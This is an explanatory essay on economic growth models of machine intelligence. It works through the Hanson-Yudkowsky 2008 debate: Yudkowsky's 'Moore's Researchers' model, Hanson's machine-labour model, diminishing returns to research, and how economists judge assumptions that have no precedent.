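# Growth models of machine intelligence: what experience can justify them, and how economists judge assumptions without precedent

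## What is a growth model, and what makes one unprecedented?

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output, or the performance of a technology, changes over time. Economists use such models to explain why output per person has risen steadily in rich countries, and they check the models against records of production, wages and investment. A smaller group of models describes an economy in which machines can do the work of people, including the work of improving machines. There are no records of such an economy, and many of these models predict growth far faster than any country has had.

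In December 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, disagreed on a blog about how to judge such models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson's model described computers that first complement and then replace human workers, and Yudkowsky's described researchers who run as software on the computers they improve. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on ideas that were not "vetted", meaning that no research community had used and refined them on real problems. Yudkowsky replied on 8 December that both models describe a world nobody has seen and that most economists would probably reject both. He asked which model had better support, judged only by how far past experience constrains the mathematics.

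### Output, machines and workers

Most economic growth models start from a production function, the rule that gives output from inputs. A common version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output per year, K is capital (machines, buildings, tools), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which determines how much the same capital and labour can produce. If A is 1, a workshop with 27 workers and 8 machines makes 18 units a year, because the cube root of 8 is 2 and 27 to the power two-thirds is 9. With 64 machines and the same workers, it makes 36. Eight times as many machines produce only twice the output because there are fewer workers to run each one. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and so does doubling A alone.

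The exponents are based on data. If firms compete, the exponent on capital equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of models of full automation, puts that share at about 33 percent today.

The next ingredient is capital accumulation, in which an economy turns part of each year's output into new machines while some of the old ones wear out. Suppose the workshop sets aside 10 percent of its output, one unit of output makes one machine, and 10 percent of the machines wear out each year. With 8 machines it makes 18 units, adds 1.8 machines and loses 0.8, so it grows. With 27 machines it makes 27 units, adds 2.7 machines and loses 2.7, so it stops growing. With a higher saving rate, it would reach a larger number of machines, but it would still stop growing. In a model of this type, lasting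 growth in output per worker has to come from better technology.

### Where better technology comes from

The modeller can assume a path for technology, say an improvement of 2 percent a year, which is roughly the developed world's rate since the Industrial Revolution. Economists call such progress exogenous, because nothing inside the model affects it. Progress is endogenous if the model produces it, usually from research. The choice matters a good deal for machine intelligence, because if technology improves by 2 percent a year whatever happens, machines that do research cannot speed it up.

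Endogenous models therefore need a second rule, the idea production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from the research input and the level already reached:

growth rate of A = α × R × A^(−β)

R is the research input, for example the number of researchers. The constant α converts research effort into progress. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, that is, how much harder each further proportional improvement becomes. With β equal to zero, a thousand researchers deliver the same percentage improvement every year for ever. With β equal to 1, they deliver half that percentage once technology has doubled. With β equal to 3, they deliver an eighth of it, and the economy needs eight times as many researchers after each doubling just to keep its pace. (Many papers also put an exponent λ on R. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work or have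 to wait for each other's results.)

Measurements of how fast research gets harder vary widely. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips improved by a far larger factor over the same years, so returns diminished less steeply than that figure suggests. Trammell and Korinek note that the research workforce grew about one fifth as quickly as the efficiency of semiconductors. If λ is one, this corresponds to a β of about 0.2, and each doubling takes some 15 percent more researchers than the one before. For the economy as a whole, the estimate they take from Bloom and colleagues corresponds to a β of about 3. The chip figure also assumes that the industry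 gained nothing from progress elsewhere, so the true returns to chip research may well be worse.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Yudkowsky explained the possible shapes of growth with a parable about savings. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His cumulative earnings still rise in a straight line, now slightly steeper. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, the balance grows by 4 percent every year. This growth is exponential because the rate stays constant, and each doubling takes the same time, here a little under 18 years.

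A bank balance would grow hyperbolically if the interest rate rose with the balance, so that a balance twice as large earned twice the rate. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and take 20 years to double for the first time.

| Level reached | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached |
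|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 20 |
| 4 | 20 years | 40 | 10 years | 30 |
| 8 | 20 years | 60 | 5 years | 35 |
| 16 | 20 years | 80 | 2.5 years | 37.5 |
| 32 | 20 years | 100 | 1.25 years | 38.75 |

The hyperbolic quantity goes to infinity at year 40, so adding rows to the table never gets past that year. Nothing physical goes to infinity, as Yudkowsky acknowledged of his own model, which has the same feature. Year 40 is best read as the date by which some part of the equation must have stopped being true. The early years can also mislead. The hyperbolic quantity starts out growing at 2.5 percent a year, more slowly than the exponential one at 3.5 percent, and an observer with only the first twenty years of somewhat noisy figures could easily mistake one for the other.

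Writers on machine intelligence commonly call growth explosive only when world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, a pace at which output doubles in about 2.6 years. The term refers to speed, so steady growth of 40 percent a year would be both explosive and exponential. If the hyperbolic quantity in the table were world output, its growth would become explosive only after year 36.

The idea production function shows how a hyperbolic curve could arise. As long as people do the research, R depends on how many people there are. If machines do it, and better technology brings proportionally more or faster machines, then R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

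growth rate of A = α × A^(1−β)

If β is below 1, the growth rate rises with the level reached, and growth is hyperbolic. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth slows down. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition, with λ in place of 1, for a fixed population whose machines have taken over research but not production. The value of 0.2 from chips is below 1 and the value of 3 from the whole economy is above it, so a modeller's choice between them nearly determines the conclusion.

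### Three ways to lack precedent

People who call a model's assumption unprecedented may mean quite different things by it, and the differences affect what evidence could help.

An assumption has a new form if it uses an equation nobody has used before. For example, a baker who has always predicted sales from the day of the week might start assuming that a long queue today brings more customers tomorrow. The rule is untried, even though the bakery and its customers are familiar. A growth equation with a term for how fast researchers think would also have a new form, because economists had no reason to include that term while all researchers thought at human speed.

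An assumption covers a new range when it applies a familiar equation to values no one has observed. For example, anyone can confirm that the spring in a kitchen scale stretches in proportion to the weight on it up to five kilograms, but this doesn't establish that it would do so at fifty. In growth models, the important example is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. According to Trammell and Korinek, the elasticity between capital and labour is no higher than one today, while models of full automation set it above one. The formula is old, but no national economy has been observed with an elasticity in that range.

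The third possibility is a new subject, where a known equation is applied to something nobody has observed. A vet who has worked out a dose per kilogram for dogs may have to treat a species no vet has treated. Even if the animal weighs as much as an ordinary dog, the rule may not carry over. The idea production function raises the same doubt once R includes machines, because its exponents come from human researchers, who have separate brains and communicate slowly. Trammell and Korinek point out that λ could be higher for research by larger, better connected systems, and that β might be lower for systems able to consider more ideas at once.

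The baker can try the new rule on last year's sales. The owner of the scale cannot learn how it behaves at fifty kilograms from old weighings, but he can load it slightly beyond five kilograms and see whether it still works. The vet has to argue from similarity, by asking which features of a dog made the rule work and whether this animal shares them. An assumption can also be new in more than one of these ways. A billion machine researchers would be a new subject, and also a new range, because the world has only around ten million human researchers.

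### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Suppose a spring stretches in proportion to every load tested, up to five kilograms. These measurements fit the rule that it always stretches in proportion to the load, but they fit equally well the rule that it does so only up to ten kilograms and then bends out of shape. Growth models have the same problem, often in a less visible form, because they contain quantities that nobody measures directly and that can offset each other.

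Wages after full automation are one example. Trammell and Korinek show that one can change two hidden coefficients in a standard production function so that the changes cancel as long as the elasticity of substitution keeps its present value. The model then fits past data exactly as well as before, but the changes no longer cancel once machines become perfect substitutes for workers. If the present elasticity is one half, doubling both coefficients preserves that fit but quadruples the predicted wage after automation.

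The same thing happens with research, where it bears directly on how fast growth could become. The data used by Bloom and colleagues give the ratio of λ to β, about one third for the whole economy, but do not show whether both numbers are large or both small. If research effort has long grown by 3 percent a year, a model with λ at 1 and β at 3 gives technology growth of 1 percent a year, and so does a model with λ at 0.1 and β at 0.3. No length of steady history would distinguish them. If machines then raised research effort a hundredfold overnight, and it went on growing at 3 percent a year, technology ten years later would stand at 3.3 times its starting level in the first model and 1.17 times in the second, compared with 1.11 times in either model without the machines. Both models eventually reach the same level, but the second takes centuries. Which model is closer to the truth depends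 on whether a large team can work in parallel or must run its experiments one after another, and a laboratory manager may know more about that than can be learned from growth statistics.

Yudkowsky gave an example from the history of chips. One hypothesis is that computing power grows exponentially in calendar time or, equivalently, in the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun. Another is that it grows exponentially in the time researchers experience while thinking and experimenting. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the two hypotheses predict the same figures for every year on record. If researchers' brains ran ten times as fast, chips would still double every 18 months under the first hypothesis, but under the second they would at first double every 1.8 months. Yudkowsky granted that measurement could not decide between the two. He preferred the second because we know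 that engineers' thinking improves chips and the motion of planets does not. That seems right, but neither hypothesis includes the number of engineers, which rose more than eighteenfold while the doublings continued.

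## How do the two models of machine growth from the 2008 debate work?

Yudkowsky published his model on 5 December 2008 in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, to illustrate what happens when the product of research speeds up the researchers. Hanson had presented his ten years earlier in an economics paper, and it includes investors, wages and prices. Better computers make researchers think faster in Yudkowsky's model, whereas in Hanson's they make workers cheaper and more numerous, and the speed of thought has no separate role.

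### Moore's Researchers

Yudkowsky begins by supposing that the engineers and scientists who improve computer chips are uploads, simulations of human brains that run as software. They run on the chips their own factories make, so each improvement lets them think faster. The rest of humanity runs on the same chips, which sustains demand for new chips and investment in factories. Robotics improves at the same pace, so the uploads also get faster hands and sensors for their experiments. He also assumes that chip technology has not yet reached any physical limit.

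The model distinguishes calendar time, t, which an outside observer would measure, from subjective time, y, which the researchers experience. If the chips run the researchers at four times human speed, they experience four months in every calendar month. Yudkowsky assumes that, under Moore's Law, computing speed doubles every 18 months of subjective time.

To keep the algebra short, he measures time in units in which computing speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. With an 18-month doubling time, one such unit lasts 18 divided by ln 2, or about 26 months. After y units of research the speed is e^y, which makes y both the time the researchers have experienced and the natural logarithm of computing speed. The speed also determines how quickly subjective time passes, so

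dy/dt = e^y

Moving the terms in y to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Rearranged, this is

y = −ln(C − t)

Computing speed is e^y, which equals 1/(C − t), so it goes to infinity as t approaches C. If the researchers start at human speed, with y and t both zero, then C is 1 and the speed becomes infinite after one unit of time, about 26 months. It reaches twice its initial value after 13 months, four times after 19.5 months and sixteen times after a little over 24. By the end of the second calendar year, the researchers have lived through 67 months.

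Yudkowsky's verbal description of the process leads to a later date than the equation. Speeds double after 18 months. The next 18 subjective months take nine calendar months, the next take four and a half, and the sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... comes to 36 months. The dates differ because the researchers move to better chips at different times. In the verbal version, they keep the old chips until the new ones are twice as fast. In the equation, they get each improvement as soon as they make it, so they run faster than human speed for most of the first doubling and finish it in 13 months. If they switched after each 10 percent improvement, the sum would be about 27 months, and if they waited for a fourfold improvement, it would be 48. Real chips come in generations, so the stepwise version is probably closer to practice, but the curve has the same shape in both.

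Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and, by his own standards, not very interesting, because it contains faster minds but no smarter ones. It also leaves out uploads copying themselves or altering their own intelligence, both of which he expected. Three days later, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he added that the equation holds only for as long as Moore's Law would have stayed exponential in a world of biological people.

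This limit follows from how he built the model. One can take any forecast R of chip progress under human researchers and run it on subjective time by writing dy/dt = R(y). Suppose human engineers would have got stuck in 2020 and needed ten years to find the next improvement. The uploads would get stuck at the same point and also need ten subjective years, which would last seven and a half calendar months if they were running at sixteen times human speed. The model therefore converts a forecast for human researchers into one for uploads, and the user has to supply the assumption about how far chips can improve.

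### Hanson's machine-labour model

Hanson announced a first version on 30 September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The version he and Yudkowsky argued about is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It starts from a production function of the usual kind, with ordinary computers as a separate input. With the parameter values Hanson chose, it reads

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

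L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education and training. Counting training as capital is one reason the exponent on labour is so low. The exponents add to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71 percent. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns because without them the model would have no steady rate of growth once machines could work.

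Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. A machine worker does exactly what a person does, so adding one of either raises output by the same amount. Ordinary computers instead make the existing workers more productive. The price of computers halves every two years, and investors can immediately turn output into machine workers, ordinary computers or other capital.

Machine workers appear when they become worth building. An investor who buys one must earn the going rate of interest and recover the fall in the machine's price. If interest is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, the machine has to earn about 40 percent of its price each year. If a human worker earns $50,000 a year, a machine worker is therefore a good investment only below about $126,000. Hanson notes that the machine could also be autonomous and borrow the money to build itself, as long as it repaid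 the loan from its wages.

Before that point, the wage is proportional to output per person, so wages rise as the economy grows. Afterwards, investors add machine workers until the wage equals the yearly cost of a machine, so the wage falls as computer prices fall. Two years later in the example, a machine costs $63,000 and its work costs $25,000 a year, so a person who does the same job can't charge more than $25,000.

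In this simplest version, machines become able to compete for every job on the same day. Hanson's second version spreads the change over time. It ranks all jobs by how much more productive a person is than a computer. Computers do every job below a border in this ranking, and people do every job above it. The border moves up as computers get cheaper. All the jobs complement each other, so cheaper work below the border makes the work above it more valuable.

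In this version, the human wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. This is why wages first rise and then fall. When people do nearly every job, losing one job in a hundred reduces their share by about 1 percent, and a small rise in output per person makes up for it. When they do only two jobs in a hundred, losing one halves their share, and output per person has to double to keep the wage the same.

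The same wage also equals the yearly cost of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the border job. Hanson used the two relations to estimate how quickly computers could take over jobs. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the line as in the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters in four years. In that time, computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level and the advantage at the border triples, so if the interest rate is constant, the wage falls to three quarters of its starting level. Output per person rises to 2.25 times its starting level.

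Long-run wages depend on the human advantage in the last few jobs. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. If it has no limit and rises steeply enough, wages can keep growing. People who own a constant share of all capital get richer in either case. Hanson also considered customers who insist on being served by a human. If such work keeps a labour exponent of 0.05, human wages again rise in step with output per person after the initial loss.

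### Growth before and after

For the simplest version, Hanson derived a formula for the steady growth rate. It adds up the contributions of better general technology, a growing population and cheaper computers, and divides the sum by a number that accounts for reinvestment. He set the growth of general technology at 1 percent a year and population growth at 1.5 percent. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. Without machine workers, growth in percent is

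(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

When machines do the work, labour becomes one more thing that computers provide. Its exponent of 0.25 moves to computers, and human population growth drops out:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

Output now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator of the growth formula is five times as large, because the fall in computer prices now affects more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. The denominator is about half as large, because more of what the economy needs can be built out of its own output. The new continuous growth rate of 45 percent raises output by 57 percent over a year. This growth is explosive but exponential, and nothing in the formula goes to infinity.

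The result depends heavily on the assumed exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20 percent and lowered the growth of general technology to keep the pre-machine rate the same, the doubling time after the change fell from 18 months to less than six, because the denominator dropped from 0.23 to about 0.08. Keeping some work exclusively human slows growth, but the effect is milder. With an exponent of 0.05 for such work, output doubles every 27 months.

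Growth this fast would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer next year want a high return for postponing consumption. With the preferences Hanson gives as an example, the interest rate rises by about as much as the growth rate, say from 5 percent to 46. A machine worker would then have to earn roughly twice as much each year relative to its price. This would only delay the fall in wages, by about two years, which is roughly how long computer prices take to halve.

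Hanson said such speeds were not reason enough to reject the model. From past jumps in world growth, he had projected that the world economy would shift to doubling every one or two years, with a median date of around 2025. He considered that date very uncertain, and the shift has not happened.

### Exogenous or endogenous?

In the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky described different parts of the same paper, whose abstract describes the model as "a simple exogenous growth model". Hanson said the paper applied a very simple endogenous model to the question of what happens to Moore's Law once computers do the work. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it treats Moore's Law as exogenous.

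In the main model, Hanson sets the paths of general technology, computer prices and human population in advance. The model then calculates how much capital people build, who does which job, what wages they earn and how fast output grows. The increase in growth from 4.3 to 45 percent comes from this model, even though technology improves no faster than before and adding machine workers does not speed up the development of computers.

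The endogenous part, a variation that takes up less than a page, uses learning by doing, the idea that producers get better with practice. General technology rises with total output so far, raised to the power 0.23, so each doubling of experience improves it by about 17 percent. Computer prices fall with accumulated experience of computers, raised to the power 0.89, so each doubling cuts the price by about 46 percent. Hanson picked these exponents to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time and the two-year halving of computer prices.

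He then let machines take over a small amount of work. When the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible, and the growth rate keeps rising. In the exogenous model, the first of these changes shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. (One intermediate line of the paper, on how fast computer prices fall, does not fit the final formula. Working through the algebra gives a rate of fall about eight times the growth of output, and with that correction the final formula holds.)

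With these values the economy is very close to instability. Hanson's rounded parameters give a doubling time of nearly 15 months, where he reports 13, so even a difference in the third decimal place matters. It is hard to believe that machines would set off runaway growth by taking over 4 percent of the role of labour, and Hanson didn't rely on this result. He presented the exogenous model as the conservative choice.

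Yudkowsky was right that the headline figures come from a model without feedback from output to technology, but Hanson was also right that he had tried such feedback. With it, his model also produced accelerating growth, so the two men's equations differ less on that possibility than their posts suggest. However, the whole world economy accelerates in Hanson's version, and his main doubt was that one project could race ahead of everyone else. Neither model addresses that doubt, because Yudkowsky's also has all of society running on the same chips.

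### What is new in each model

The table sorts the main assumptions of both models by the way in which they lack precedent.

| | Moore's Researchers | Hanson's machine-labour model |
|---|---|---|
| New form | Chip progress depends on the time researchers experience, and chip speed determines how fast that time passes | Very little: machine workers are added to human workers inside a standard production function |
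| New range | Researchers think at many times human speed | The exponent on computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27; the machine workforce doubles about every ten months |
| New subject | Uploads do the research, buy the chips and pay for the factories | Machines can do any human job, and investors can build them without delay |

Hanson's model has the more familiar equations but applies them far outside the observed range. The ten-month figure in the table follows from his numbers, since the machine workforce has to grow at the combined rate of output growth and the fall in computer prices, or about 80 percent a year. No country's workforce has grown at anything like that rate. The model also assumes that new capital is available immediately. This does little harm when output doubles every 16 years, but when it doubles every 18 months, leaving out the two years needed to build a factory is a serious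 omission.

Moore's Researchers has a less familiar equation than the other model and makes fewer assumptions about prices and saving. In the first doubling or two, its researchers would work only a few times faster than humans and make improvements of a size the industry has made many times before. The unfamiliar parts are the link between chip speed and research speed, and the claim that everything research needs will speed up along with the researchers.

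### Adding diminishing returns to Moore's Researchers

Hanson raised a more specific objection on 7 December. He wrote that if you pick two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, the mathematics can suggest growth to infinity. Economists have measured diminishing returns for chips, so you can put the missing term back and see how much changes.

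Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, and a rough calculation from that figure supports the β of about 0.2. If computing power doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold increase over 20 doublings is about 15 percent more researchers per doubling, which is what a β of 0.2 implies.

In the idea production function, the growth rate of computing power A is α × R × A^(−β). Set both A and the research input R to 1 at the start, and let α be 3.85 percent a month, which is the rate that doubles computing power in 18 months. Next, suppose that a share s of research input scales with computing power while the rest stays as it is, so that R = A^s. If s is 1, doubling computing power doubles research. If s is 0.5, it raises research by 41 percent. The equation becomes

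growth rate of A = α × A^(s − β)

If s is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement and becomes infinite after 26/(s − β) months. If s equals β, growth is exponential, and if s is smaller, growth slows. The table uses a β of 0.2.

| Share s | Time to first doubling | Time to a 32-fold improvement | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 30 months | Goes to infinity after about 32 months |
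| 0.5 | 16 months | 56 months | Goes to infinity after about 87 months |
| 0.2 | 18 months | 90 months | Doubles every 18 months |
| 0.1 | 19 months | 108 months | Each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last |

With s at 1, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, diminishing returns postpone the date from 26 months to 32. This delay may be too long, because Yudkowsky put the whole economy on the chips. If the society of uploads kept expanding its research workforce by 15 percent every 18 subjective months, the extra researchers would exactly offset the diminishing returns, and the date would be 26 months again. Hanson was right that a term for diminishing returns was missing, but at the value measured for chips it makes little difference to this scenario. At the value of 3 estimated for the economy as a whole, the loop could never sustain itself, because s can't exceed 1.

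The measured value also comes from an industry that hired more researchers, whereas the uploads are researchers who work faster. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that the two differ, because a hundred times as many people seldom achieve as much as the same people working a hundred times as long. If larger teams duplicate some of their work, part of the 15 percent reflects that waste, and β itself is below 0.2. For example, if λ (the exponent on the number of researchers) is 0.5, the same data imply a β of 0.1. With faster researchers, the model would then go to infinity after 29 months.

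The value of s matters much more, and Yudkowsky's post contains a way to estimate it. He imagined giving chip researchers better computers, but not the knowledge used to build them, and asked how much faster they would progress. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast, which means that s is 1. For Intel's human engineers, who only use computers, he imagined machines from ten years ahead and guessed that the doubling time in Moore's Law would fall only from 18 months to about 17. Ten years brings a roughly hundredfold improvement, so his guess implies an s of about 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.2.

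A commenter named Jed, who said he had worked at Intel for some years, thought this guess was much too low. He wrote that chip designers depend on physical simulations, so the time for a design cycle would shrink nearly in proportion to the increase in computing power. He was less sure about manufacturing processes, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip. Developing them requires a lot of physical experimentation, and he expected that much of it would go no faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily the designers relied on simulation. One former employee's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that s could be close to 1 for chip design and close to zero for manufacturing research, so no single value would describe both.

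The table also assumes that the part of research that doesn't scale with computing power stays constant, but in the past it grew. If s is 0.1 and this other part keeps growing by 15 percent every 18 months, progress gradually speeds up instead of slowing down, until computing power doubles about every ten months. A weak loop can therefore still make a noticeable difference when people keep adding resources from outside.

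The rule R = A^s has a more important implicit assumption, which is that enough additional thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With s at 0.5, researchers with the same laboratories but a hundred times the computing power get ten times as much done, and with ten thousand times the computing power they get a hundred times as much done. This may be reasonable for small changes, since careful analysis can save some experiments. It is much less plausible for large ones, and the model goes to infinity only by assuming that the rule holds without limit.

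Suppose instead that each doubling requires six months of thinking and then twelve months of experiments and factory construction, and that neither can replace the other. When the researchers think twice as fast, a doubling takes 15 months instead of 18, and when they think four times as fast it takes 13.5. With infinitely fast researchers it would still take 12. Growth would stay exponential, at no more than one and a half times the original speed.

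Diminishing returns would slow growth further. If the number of laboratories and factories is fixed and each doubling needs 15 percent more physical work than the last, after five doublings this work takes 24 months instead of 12. Computing power would then grow more slowly than it did under human engineers at the start, however fast the uploads could think. Yudkowsky avoided this outcome by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. He noted that if they became the limiting resource, one should replace Moore's Law with a forecast of their progress, measured in the time the machines themselves have been at work.

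## Is being vetted by experience a fair test between them?

Hanson's demand for vetted concepts sounds neutral, but Yudkowsky suspected that it would let Hanson's model in and keep his own out.

### Hanson's case for tested concepts

Hanson explained the rule with the example of a hammer in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (19 November 2008), one of the posts reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in the recoil. To judge it as a wall decoration, you need only its colour and texture. For him, an abstraction is a choice of which details to keep. He argued that research on innovation and economic growth had found the details that matter when a large system grows, and that these would still be useful for machine minds, even though such minds differ from everything before them.

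Hanson gave the reason for the rule on 3 December, in *Test Near, Apply Far*. New mechanisms are very easy to invent, so people should check them where facts are plentiful before using them where facts are scarce. For example, an astronomer might explain the vast voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter that fills them. Hanson would want the astronomer to find or make some of that matter nearby first.

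Suppose, as a made-up example, that people propose a hundred mechanisms and five are right. If all five pass a test on familiar cases, and one in ten of the wrong ones also does, about fifteen pass in total. A mechanism that passes then has about a one-in-three chance of being right, up from 5 percent. The test raises this chance only if wrong mechanisms fail on familiar cases more often than right ones do.

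Hanson believed that growth economics had done this checking, because thousands of researchers had applied its concepts for decades. He also thought these researchers had plenty of experience with loops in which different kinds of growth speed each other up. A larger population has more people to invent things, cheaper transport lets factories serve larger markets, and cheaper data storage lets firms study more of what they do. But he wrote in *Wrapping Up* on 7 December that dozens of such factors usually add up to exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

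Hanson's closest example of a deliberate loop was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team first showed the computer mouse to the public in 1968 and anticipated much of modern computing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI bewildering. Engelbart's case is at best weak evidence about machines that do research, because his tools helped people who still had to do the thinking themselves.

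### Do loops usually produce steady growth?

Consider two technologies that help each other, such as chips and the software that engineers use to design them. Suppose each of them grows according to the rule

growth rate = c × (level of the other)^p × (own level)^(−q)

The exponent p measures how much one technology helps the other, and q measures how quickly its own improvements get harder. If both technologies start at the same level, they stay equal, and their growth rate is proportional to that level raised to the power p − q. With q at 0.5, each doubling of the level lowers the growth rate by 13 percent if p is 0.3 and raises it by 7 percent if p is 0.6. Hanson was therefore right that a loop's existence settles very little, because the loop must also be stronger than the effects that slow it down.

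However, steady growth would then require p to equal q exactly, and it would be strange for that to have happened by luck. Yudkowsky similarly expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would keep it growing at a pace people could follow.

A simpler explanation for steady growth is that something outside the loop sets the pace. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year and β is 3, for example, technology growth settles at 1 percent a year without any fine balance. If technology got ahead of this path, the next improvement would take more research, and growth would slow until the researchers caught up. This works as long as better technology doesn't produce more researchers.

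If this is roughly how modern economies have grown, Hanson's regularity held because people did the research, and their number did not double whenever technology did. If machines did the research, their number could. The regularity would then be good evidence about economies that have to train their researchers, but much weaker evidence about one that can manufacture them.

The same explanation also weakens Yudkowsky's argument. An AI project that keeps receiving staff, money and chips from outside can grow smoothly without an exact balance. His claim that growth must either stall or take off applies only once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself.

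Hanson attacked that argument differently in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. He imagined a company that examines many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. The company would make billions in the fast cases, so it asks investors for a million dollars even if the chance of a fast case is only 0.1 percent. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, no matter how many of the possible equations allow it. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents such growth. That is true, but Hanson's point was about how often such growth happens, and the answer depends on which cases one counts.

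### Choosing the comparison cases

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's rule left out the most important step, deciding what to compare with what. In a list of uses for a hammer, Hanson had written that the burden of carrying one in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is a great nuisance to carry. We see at once that shape matters too, because we picture trying to fit the pin into the kit. He concluded that people choose and correct their abstractions by thinking about causes, so the causal reasoning has to come first.

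He later complained that debates about AI turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side names a favourite group of past cases and refuses to consider any other. He said Hanson always chose the farming and industrial revolutions. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson quoted the complaint and denied believing in one true analogy. He said that past jumps in growth provide only a weak starting estimate, which better evidence can change.

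Hanson's estimate works roughly as follows. Over the last few million years, many dozens of factors that affect growth have appeared, disappeared or changed in importance, but overall growth rates have made only three large and lasting jumps. Hanson granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but most new factors do not cause a jump. If one counts sixty factors, for example, three jumps imply a chance of 5 percent per factor.

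Yudkowsky preferred to compare self-improving AI with the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human intelligence. Both transformed the world, so his rate is two out of two. The same history can yield anything from 5 percent to near certainty, depending on which events are compared. Neither figure deserves much trust, because nobody has a principled way to count factors, so sixty could as easily be twenty or six hundred, and Yudkowsky chose his cases partly because their effects were so large.

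Hanson proposed settling such disputes with growth economists' categories, because their field comes closest to studying broad increases in capability. This is sensible when the categories include the feature in dispute. But Yudkowsky had asked him which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson answered that this was very hard to say, and that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Relying on tested categories can therefore be good policy in general and still fail in the rare cases that matter most here.

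### What the data constrain

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, published on 4 December, Yudkowsky argued that history may have had little influence on a model even if the model fits it. His example was a theory of growth in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, N ideas allow N!/(3!(N − 3)!) combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, and two hundred give about 1.3 million. Under the theory, there are far more combinations than people can explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers.

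All the later results use only this last statement. A theory with pairs of ideas, or with no formula, would fit the same data. So when such a theory succeeds, the evidence supports the claim that ideas are plentiful, but not the account of where they come from. Yudkowsky objected to using the theory to predict what happens when research itself becomes cheap, not to the theory as economics.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky therefore thought that economics was useless as a source of concepts, or that his own concepts were just as good. But Yudkowsky's concepts had been tested even less than those of economics. For example, he had claimed that natural selection met no diminishing returns as it improved brains. His evidence was that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he did not know whether any biologist had studied the question. Hanson said this evidence was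 far from sufficient.

Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard equation before it stopped being vetted. He wanted Hanson to state the criterion openly, so that people couldn't use it only against models whose conclusions they disliked. Hanson answered that a simple model should have one quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and the speed at which they think. He said that a model that includes only speed implicitly holds everything else constant.

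This is a reasonable convention for human workers, but it can hide the effect in dispute. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, while the same researchers thinking a hundred times as fast might make progress up to a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky added that the owner of faster chips can choose between more researchers and faster ones. This shows only that the benefit is at least that of faster thinking with the same equipment. He concluded that it must be at least as large as if time itself ran a hundred times faster, which goes too far because faster time would also speed up laboratories and deliveries.

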